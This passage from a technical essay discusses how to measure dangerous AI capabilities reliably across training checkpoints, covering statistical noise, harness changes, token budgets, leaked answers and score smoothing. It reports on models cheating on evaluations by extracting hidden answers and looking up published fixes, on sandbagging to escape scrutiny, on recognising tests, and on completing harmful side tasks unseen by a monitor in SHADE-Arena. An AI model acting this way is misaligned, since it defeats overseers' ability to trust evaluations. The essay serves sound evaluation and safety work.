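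The agents sometimes reached the answer by a route that the milestones did not cover, which made them look less capable than they were. This bias is a serious flaw in a safety test. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the milestone method, and they expect the bias to grow on more complex tasks.

Counting steps can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model goes from completing 8 steps to 14 but cannot get past step 15, its average rises a lot while its chance of finishing stays at zero.

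Failure at every milestone is also weak evidence about a long campaign unless evaluators know what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones. They asked how many attempts a campaign could include before these failures no longer showed, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the campaign had at most a 1 percent chance of success. An attempt here is one try at one milestone.

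If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, and the record covers only 10 attempts. An intruder who keeps access to a computer after a failed step is closer to the second case.

Even these figures depend on assumptions that the test doesn't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that there is no other route to the goal. They also assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever happened earlier in the campaign.

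### The probability of a known solution

If evaluators already have a correct solution, they can measure how likely the model is to write it without sampling from the model. They give the model the task followed by the solution, then multiply the probabilities it assigns to the solution's tokens to get the probability of the whole solution. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure a probability of one in a billion as easily as one in ten.

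In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this measure for harmful instructions. For each of 19 chemical and biological substances, they chose one specific harmful answer and computed its probability after each of many prompts. They also measured the probability of a single informative keyword within the answer.

The main drawback of this measure is that it counts only one correct solution, while a task usually has many. Jones and colleagues give the example of two sentences with the same instructions in a different order, only one of which is counted. The total probability of a correct answer may therefore be far higher than the measured one. In a further experiment, they sampled complete answers and checked each for the keyword, which is closer to what matters but takes much more compute.

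Changes in style are a bigger problem when comparing checkpoints. If the average (geometric mean) probability per token rises from 0.80 to 0.82, the probability of a 40-token solution rises by a factor of 2.7. A checkpoint could gain that much because training made its writing more like the reference solution, or lose that much because training taught it to answer in another format. The developer could use several solutions written in different styles and check whether the model's probability for harmless text in those styles has also changed.

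Long agentic tasks have no single natural solution, since each action depends on what the tools return. Phuong and colleagues tried a rougher method for these, in which a human expert guides the agent. At each step the model produces several possible actions, the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns them, and the expert picks the first one that seems useful. If the expert picks the action in position $i$, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$.

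That factor is at most one half, even when nearly every action the model proposes would work, so ten easy steps would reduce the estimate to less than 0.1 percent. Højmark and colleagues found that the method's estimates were far below the actual solve rates and showed little correlation with them. They consider the method unreliable for decisions about safety.

### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

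Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may send it billions. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to use a small test to predict how a model would respond to the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set.

They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the dangerous behaviour. They then convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top scores often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then at the top end

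$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In a made-up example, the top 1 percent of prompts have elicitation probabilities above 0.01 percent, and the top 0.1 percent have probabilities above 0.1 percent. The extended line predicts that the best prompt in 10,000 would succeed about 0.6 percent of the time and the best in 100,000 about 2 percent.

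For the harmful instructions, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the best prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. But some errors were very large, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50.

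A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a rare failure is likely in deployment, but it is far too coarse to detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent between checkpoints. The line is fitted to only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. A developer comparing checkpoints should at least use the same prompts for both and repeat the fit on resampled sets to see how much the forecast changes.

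The method also assumes that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, but real attackers adapt. Its main misuse test concerned models trained to refuse. Such a model may be able to give the answer but do so only rarely, so a better prompt can elicit it. If a model lacks the ability, no prompt in the set will elicit it, and extrapolating gives a probability for something the model can't do. The forecasts would need separate testing on agentic capabilities.

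### Are sudden jumps real?

The methods above can give early warning only if ability grows gradually while the score is still zero. Researchers dispute whether it does. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that extrapolating from smaller models' performance cannot predict such abilities.

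*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the apparent jumps to researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a model is adding numbers, and a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. As the model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its share of correct answers goes from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent. The score seems to jump, although the underlying skill has improved steadily. Quanta Magazine reports that progress looked gradual when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers. Other scientists replied that this did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

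Some later evidence supports that reply. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training). They tested the models on longer problems than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error.

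As model size increased, the share of successful training runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model of each size would often see a sudden breakthrough, at a size that depended partly on luck. There was also a real jump at the small end of the scale, where successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers.

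Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its final layers 80 times, each time continuing its training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some models scored near zero and others scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. The low-scoring models had failed to learn the answer format, so the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

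The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Zhao and colleagues experimented on small or partly reset models, and they compared separate training runs rather than successive checkpoints of one run. Their results still give a developer reason not to assume that the next model will follow the last one's curve, even if the training recipe is nearly the same.

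All-or-nothing scoring is also often the right measure of harm. An attack that completes 31 of 32 steps does not take over the network, so the danger can rise suddenly even if the model's skill improves gradually. Developers therefore have good reason to track partial credit for warning signs and full completions for what the model can already do, although flat partial scores are only weak reassurance.

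### When nearly every run succeeds

The same problems occur near 100 percent. Telling a 98 percent success rate from a 99 percent one also takes about 2,300 runs per checkpoint. The difference matters for an operation that has to work every time. The chance of succeeding in all of 100 independent attempts (pass^100) is 13 percent with a 98 percent success rate and 37 percent with a 99 percent rate.

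AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks has run into this problem. AISI uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. Only six tasks are estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest is estimated to take 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time under that limit, and completed the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

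To find a model's time horizon, AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. Without them, the data show that the horizon is long but not how long, which is why AISI reports large upper error bars for both models. This uncertainty carries over to any doubling time calculated using these models.

The lower limit is also less certain than a perfect score suggests. If a model solves all six tasks, reversing the calculation for zero successes gives 95 percent confidence only that the model can solve at least 61 percent of tasks of that kind. Showing 80 percent would require solving 14 out of 14 tasks. Running the same six tasks more often would not help. AISI's estimate does not depend on these six alone, because it also uses the shorter tasks. AISI notes that a larger sample could include long tasks that models find harder or easier, and that it has few human completion times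 for the six it uses.

Making a test harder for the model can keep the test informative. Without the token limit, models succeed so often on AISI's tests that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps results comparable between models, but AISI acknowledges that these results understate what the models can do. A developer could use such a restricted test to track change, but would need an unrestricted one to judge how dangerous the model is.

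When checkpoints solve nearly every task, the lasting solution is to build harder ones. AISI is building new simulated networks and adding active defences to them. Until such tasks exist, two checkpoints that both solve everything may still differ greatly in ability, and an equivalence test would pass only because the tasks are too easy to reveal the difference.

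## Changes in the test that look like changes in the model

A score can also rise or fall because the test has changed. Suppose the developer of the invented series switches to a harness that adds 4 points to every checkpoint's success rate. With 4 runs per task, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 2.5 points on the fixed tasks, so the developer might attribute the rise to chance. With 64 runs per task, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the rise would look certain even though the model hadn't improved.

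This kind of shift is a **systematic error**. It pushes all runs under the same conditions in the same direction, so repetition doesn't average it away:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{change in capability} + \text{change in systematic error} + \text{noise}$$

More runs reduce noise but not systematic error. Systematic error cancels out of the difference between two checkpoints' scores if it affects both equally. It doesn't cancel if someone alters the test between checkpoints, or if the newer checkpoint responds differently to the same test, for instance by refusing more often or by cheating.

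### Harnesses and computing infrastructure

The settings of a harness can determine whether a model scores higher than its predecessor, lower, or about the same. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on SHADE-Arena, where a model has to complete a long task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of an AI monitor. When the models could reason at length before acting, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 percent of the time, significantly more often than earlier models, including its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Without that reasoning, Opus 4.6 succeeded 16 percent of the time and Opus 4.5 succeeded 26 percent of the time. When the models could plan in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor, the two did about equally well.

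Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how the computers that run a test affect its scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources, keeping the Claude model, harness and tasks the same. The strictest setting ended any attempt that exceeded the resources recommended for the task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

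Infrastructure errors affected 5.8 percent of tasks at the strictest setting, 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources and 0.5 percent with no limit. The success rate didn't clearly change as resources rose to three times the recommended amount, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the model use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software libraries.

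A high rate of crashed runs is therefore a useful but incomplete warning sign, and developers also need to record the resource limits. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a standard set of data analysis libraries and run out of memory before they write any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. If training switched a model from writing its own code to installing the libraries, its score under a tight limit could fall without any loss of skill.

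The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it did not measure this formally. It advises doubting leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks a score covers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70 percent of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full benchmark would be 67 percent. A developer can avoid this error by comparing checkpoints only on tasks that both attempted.

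### Fixed token budgets

AISI limits each attempt in its suite of shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens. This keeps results comparable between models and stops the suite from saturating, but it hides what a model could do with more tokens. In other tests on these tasks, AISI found that models solved around 8 percent of them only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

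A fixed token budget underestimates newer models more than older ones because, according to AISI, recent models gain the most from extra tokens. In an invented example, an older model scores 15 percent with a small budget and 17 percent with a large one, while a newer model scores 24 and 36 percent. The rise from the older model to the newer one is 9 points with the small budget and 19 with the large one. Keeping the budget fixed prevents the false rise that a bigger budget would cause, but it can also hide part of a real rise.

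A token budget is probably too small if many runs end because they ran out of tokens, or if the success rate is still rising at the limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a check for sufficient tokens among the steps of every evaluation. If resources allow, a developer should set a generous limit and record how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. It can then calculate the success rate at any smaller budget from the same runs, provided the model doesn't adjust how it works to the budget it is given.

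### Graders, faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken, and warns that such flaws can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a model that could solve 20 percent of the sound tasks would score 14 percent overall. Repairing the broken tasks before the next checkpoint would raise the score by 6 points even if the model stayed the same. Leaving them broken would make real changes look smaller, since a 10-point rise on sound tasks would appear as 7 points.

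Changing the grader has the same effect as a repair. A developer can detect this effect by keeping the transcript of each run, the complete record of what the model wrote and did, and having the new grader mark the old transcripts. This requires no new runs. If the marks change, the grader accounts for part of any change in the score.

An unchanged grader can also mislead. Anthropic distinguishes a transcript from an outcome with the example of an agent that reports having booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the agent's report could give a checkpoint a higher score just because its claims had become more confident.

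Leaked answers raise scores in a similar way. They may have been in the training data, or the model may find them during the test. To look for leaks in training data, evaluators can compare results on public and private tasks. METR (2026) did this in March for its suite of software tasks, about 15 percent of which are public. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. For most models, removing the public tasks changed the time horizon by no more than 5 to 10 percent. For Opus 4.6, the time horizon fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to about 7.

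METR doubts that there was a leak, although a leak would produce this pattern. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86 percent of attempts, compared with between 0 and 50 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. These tasks involve optimising programs, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere. A gap between public and private tasks is clear evidence of a leak only if the two sets are otherwise alike.

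When a model looks up answers during a test, the transcript contains traces of it. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, examined runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63 percent of the successful runs the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the software's change history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved many of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. Some of the fall may also come from losing legitimate uses of the internet.

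Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, so the gap between the two models grew from 12 to 19 points. The effect of the leak therefore did not cancel out, even though both models took the same test. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, though this one doesn't favour its own product.

### Cheating

Looking up a published answer is one of several ways a model can cheat on a test. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests.

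The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting the runs as failures gives too low an estimate if the model could have solved some of these tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives too high an estimate, because finding an answer in hidden code doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about such a capable model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

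The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double about every four months, as AISI estimates from METR's data, changing the scoring rule shifts the result as much as about a year and a half of progress would. No plausible number of extra runs would remove this difference.

METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research and development. This approach is reasonable, but the trend can't rule out a sudden departure from it.

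Cheating can distort comparisons between checkpoints even when the scoring rule stays fixed. If training stopped a model from cheating on tasks it could solve honestly, its score under METR's usual rule would rise without any gain in ability. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often models cheat, so an edit made for unrelated reasons could change the score.

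Cheating is easiest to recognise in transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalises any new score. A developer that does the same should publish each checkpoint's cheating rate and its score under all three rules. The rate of detected cheating could fall without models cheating less. METR warns that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have learned to evade detection.

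### A revised calculation

An estimate can change even when every run and every grade stays the same. METR derives the time horizon from a curve in which the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For a task of length $t$,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve falls. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves. Correcting this lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

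The penalty mattered most for strong models because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to make them fail, so much of their curve is extrapolated. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of two-hour tasks. The formula gives a time horizon of 8.7 hours with $\beta = 1.5$ and 12.5 hours with a shallower curve, $\beta = 1.2$. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the time horizon instead, so the mistake made progress look faster than it was.

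In another check, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than the model's real performance, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which extended it towards longer tasks. A checkpoint that became more reliable on easy tasks could therefore appear to have lost ability on hard ones.

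Fitting other reasonable curves lowers METR's time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 35 percent. Most of the resulting estimates stay within METR's published intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks a more important source of uncertainty. Still, comparing a new figure with one calculated by an earlier method could make a correction look like a loss of capability. A developer tracking checkpoints can avoid this by storing the raw results and recalculating the whole series after any change in the method.

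### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

The clearest sign that refusals have lowered a score is that it falls in safety-trained checkpoints but not in helpful-only ones. Anthropic saw this pattern in Opus 4.6 on three tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later safety-trained checkpoints often refused and scored low, while the helpful-only checkpoint did not refuse and scored high.

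Evaluators without a helpful-only version could leave refusals out and calculate the success rate from the remaining runs. This works only if the model is equally likely to refuse tasks it can and can't do. Suppose a model could succeed in 20 of 100 runs but refuses 10 of those 20. It scores 10 percent, and leaving out the refusals raises this only to 11 percent.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Hiding a dangerous capability this way might help it avoid extra scrutiny or safeguards. Sandbagging is harder to detect than an open refusal because a deliberate mistake can look like a genuine one.

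Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 in several ways, including a review of 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from its dangerous capability evaluations. The transcripts came from two partly trained checkpoints, the final one and a helpful-only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness and any sign that the model was considering them, and scored how unusual or concerning the transcript seemed. A researcher then checked the grader's response wherever it reported any sign of sandbagging or gave a concern score of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

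If a grader finds no explicit sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the share of transcripts that contain it. That limit assumes that the grader misses no cases, and it doesn't cover a model that underperforms without writing about it.

To look for silent sandbagging, Anthropic searched for tasks on which later checkpoints did worse. It resampled the results and flagged a task if an earlier checkpoint's 30th percentile score was higher than a later checkpoint's 70th percentile score. Of about 200 tasks with at least five trials on two or more checkpoints, eight met this condition:

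| Tasks flagged | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| 3 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later safety-trained checkpoints refused |
| 2 on AI research | Scores were close to the maximum, and the tasks were prone to cheating |
| 1 on hacking | A quirk in shorter contexts, which did not affect success with a longer one |
| 2 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Not clearly understood, but probably harmless variation in behaviour |

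With so many tasks and as few as five trials per checkpoint, chance could account for some of these falls. Rerunning the two unexplained tasks would help to settle that. The method also detects only falls, so it would miss a model that had underperformed since the first checkpoint, or one whose growing ability made up for what it held back.

Anthropic also suppressed patterns in Opus 4.6's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and separately those associated with refusing, while the model answered questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology knowledge. If the model had been holding back because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition might have raised its scores. The scores did not change significantly. This is some evidence against sandbagging, but LAB-Bench isn't one of the dangerous capability evaluations that Anthropic's policy requires. In a separate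 test of blackmail, the same kind of suppression reduced but did not eliminate the model's unspoken awareness of being tested.

Anthropic acknowledges that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" by its review of falling scores. It thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes writing about it, but says this may become a larger concern with more capable models.

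### Re-running an old checkpoint

The main remedy for a changed test is to run an old checkpoint again under the new conditions. Since the checkpoint itself is the same, any change in its score beyond noise must come from the test. This works like a null test whose two samples come from different set-ups.

Suppose the developer of the invented series replaced its harness between checkpoints D and E. The recorded scores are 16 percent for D with the old harness and 21 percent for E with the new one, a rise of 5 points. The developer then runs D with the new harness and gets 19 percent. The rise splits into two parts:

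$$\underbrace{21-16}_{\text{observed: }+5} = \underbrace{(19-16)}_{\text{test part: }+3} + \underbrace{(21-19)}_{\text{model part: }+2}$$

Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from the harness. With the new harness, checkpoint D also scores 1 point below the danger threshold of 20 percent instead of 4. If the new harness is closer to what an attacker could use, the developer had been underestimating D's capabilities.

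Both parts are still noisy. With 4 runs per task and an equal split between run and task variance, the standard error of the model part is about 2.8 points on these 50 tasks, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to +8. If D's repeat score is too high by chance, the test part will be too large and the model part too small by the same amount. Quadrupling the runs of D and E with the new harness would halve the standard error of the model part. The developer wouldn't need to run the old harness again, because the model part doesn't use D's original score.

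The split also assumes that the harness helps D and E equally. To check this, the developer could run E with the old harness as well:

| Success rate (invented) | Old harness | New harness | Effect of the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint D | 16% | 19% | +3 |
| Checkpoint E | 17% | 21% | +4 |
| Improvement from D to E | +1 | +2 | |

Here, E is 1 point better than D with the old harness and 2 points better with the new one. This discrepancy is too small to distinguish from noise. If it were large and persistent, there would be no single correct way to split the score change between the model and the harness, and the developer should report both splits.

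Re-running D can't correct for changes in how the model behaves during a test. If E refuses or cheats more often than D, the effect on its score is counted as part of the change in the model, so the developer still has to read transcripts and compare helpful-only versions of D and E.

METR (2026) carried out a revision of this kind in January, when it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. For some models, it also ran the old tasks on the new software, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

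| 50 percent time horizon in minutes | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |

For Opus 4.5, the new software lowered the estimate by 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by 50. These figures are uncertain, and METR attributes part of the differences to run noise. A paired comparison of scores on individual tasks, which is more sensitive, showed that o3 and the older GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, while the other three models tested showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the overall change.

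The revision lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent but raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two estimates cover slightly different sets of models. A developer that re-ran only one old checkpoint would have missed this, so developers should re-run at least one weak and one strong checkpoint to see whether the new test also changes the apparent speed of progress.

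METR released another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Again, the two series can be safely compared only through models with results on both the old and new tasks.

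Such links can become impossible to make later. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A developer can keep its own checkpoints, along with the harness, tasks and raw results from each round of testing, and re-run one or two old checkpoints whenever it tests a new one.

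## Smoothing a series of checkpoints and raising an alarm

Scores can rise and fall from checkpoint to checkpoint even when the test stays the same and the developer has run it often enough to remove nearly all run noise. Each training step adjusts the model to the latest batch of data, which may happen to help on some test tasks and hurt on others. Training noise is the resulting variation between neighbouring checkpoints, or between training runs that differ only in random choices. Neighbouring checkpoints are different models, so the differences between them are real even if they don't last. Repeating the test on a checkpoint helps measure these differences more precisely but doesn't remove them.

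### How much scores vary during training

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured training noise on 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. They define it as the standard deviation of a model's scores $m_i$ at its last $n$ checkpoints, divided by the average score $\bar m$:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{\bar m}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-\bar m)^2}$$

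Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a range of 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion parameters. The highest and lowest of 30 normally distributed scores are typically about four standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation was probably about 0.4 points.

A developer already has the last checkpoints of a run, so measuring the noise between them takes no extra training. To test whether this noise is a good guide to noise from other sources, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting values and ten with the training data in different orders. Benchmarks with a lot of noise between a run's last checkpoints also had a lot of noise between starting values (an R² of 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and over the whole of a run (0.95). An R² of 1 would mean that one kind of noise predicts the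 other perfectly. The last checkpoints can therefore help a developer identify noisy benchmarks, but a high R² doesn't mean that the different kinds of noise are equally large.

Estimating the noise well takes a fair number of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues sampled from the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that, on 34 of 39 benchmarks, 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the noise to within 20 percent of the value from all 30. This is somewhat optimistic, because each sample contained two-thirds of the checkpoints it was compared with. An estimate from 20 independent, normally distributed scores would fall within 20 percent of the true noise only about 78 percent of the time. With six checkpoints, as in the invented series, the estimate is typically off by about a third.

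The developer also has to subtract run noise, which adds to the spread of scores. Suppose the scores of late checkpoints on the invented suite had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, or a variance of about 6.2 square points. Run noise on the 50 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it accounts for 3.2 square points of that variance. The remaining 3.0 square points are training noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

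*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how much its scores fluctuated. Over the last fifth of the largest model's training, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for its overall score and 2.9 points for its score on multiple-choice questions. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong.

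These results come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Scores also fluctuate in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two such runs in which scores on a quick 19-item check never fell below 14 but varied widely between nearby checkpoints. Some of that variation may be run noise. A developer can't safely assume that any of these figures hold for long agentic tasks, so it should measure training noise on its own suite.

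A finer measure than accuracy can make the series less noisy. When Heineman and colleagues used the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, the spread between models rose from 2 times the training noise to 42 times on the coding benchmark MBPP, and from 1.2 times to 7 times on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. For dangerous capabilities, this probability has the drawbacks of any measure based on a known solution, including sensitivity to changes in style.

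### An average describes the training run

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints reduces both run noise and training noise. Heineman and colleagues tested whether this averaging helps predict how larger models trained on different datasets will rank, based on the ranking of small models trained on the same datasets. Replacing the last checkpoint's score with an average over the last few raised the share of correctly predicted pairs from 68.9 to 71.3 percent, using the average of all 30 benchmarks.

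Averaging over checkpoints can help far more in a single comparison. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), one training method appeared to improve a model's score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at step 10,000. On average over six checkpoints, the method lowered the score by 0.28 points, and the score was higher with the method at only two of the six.

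When a developer is choosing a training method, the average across checkpoints is the right summary. But people use a single checkpoint. Suppose five neighbouring checkpoints have true success rates of 17, 18, 18, 19 and 23 percent. Their average is 19 percent, just below the danger threshold of 20 percent in the invented example. If the developer releases the fifth checkpoint, users get a model that is above the threshold.

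Developers are also unlikely to pick the released checkpoint at random. Nishida and colleagues say it is common to choose the checkpoint with the highest validation score, and both released GitHub Copilot models had the highest score of their run on the quick check. If a developer selects for coding skill, and coding skill helps with hacking, the chosen checkpoint will probably be above average at hacking too.

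A checkpoint's score on a fixed suite has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{level of the training run} + \text{checkpoint's own deviation} + \text{run noise}$$

Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints shrinks both the checkpoint's own deviation and the evaluation noise, while repeating the evaluation on one checkpoint shrinks only the noise. An estimate used for a safety decision has to keep the checkpoint's own deviation, so a developer that sees one unusually high score should repeat the evaluation on that checkpoint before averaging its score with its neighbours' scores.

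Some developers average the models themselves. Nishida and colleagues averaged the parameters of up to 20 neighbouring checkpoints, which produced a new model whose scores were steadier and often higher. According to *MaP* (2025), merging four to eight checkpoints is enough to make most training curves considerably more stable. A developer can release a merged model, but that model is then the one to test, because its success rate on dangerous tasks may differ from the average rate of the checkpoints merged into it.

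### Three ways to smooth

The simplest method is a moving average, which gives equal weight to the last $m$ scores:

$$\bar y_t = \frac{1}{m}\left(y_t + y_{t-1} + \dots + y_{t-m+1}\right)$$

If the true success rate is constant, a moving average over the last $m$ checkpoints divides the noise variance by $m$. If the rate rises steadily, the average lags $(m-1)/2$ checkpoints behind it.

Exponential smoothing gives the most recent score a weight $w$ and the previous smoothed value the rest:

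$$s_t = w\,y_t + (1-w)\,s_{t-1}$$

Each older score then gets $1-w$ times the weight of the one after it. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, Roberts introduced these charts in 1959 under the name "geometric moving average".

The local-level model provides a way to choose the weight. It assumes that the true success rate $\mu_t$ takes a random step between checkpoints and that each score measures it with some error:

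$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

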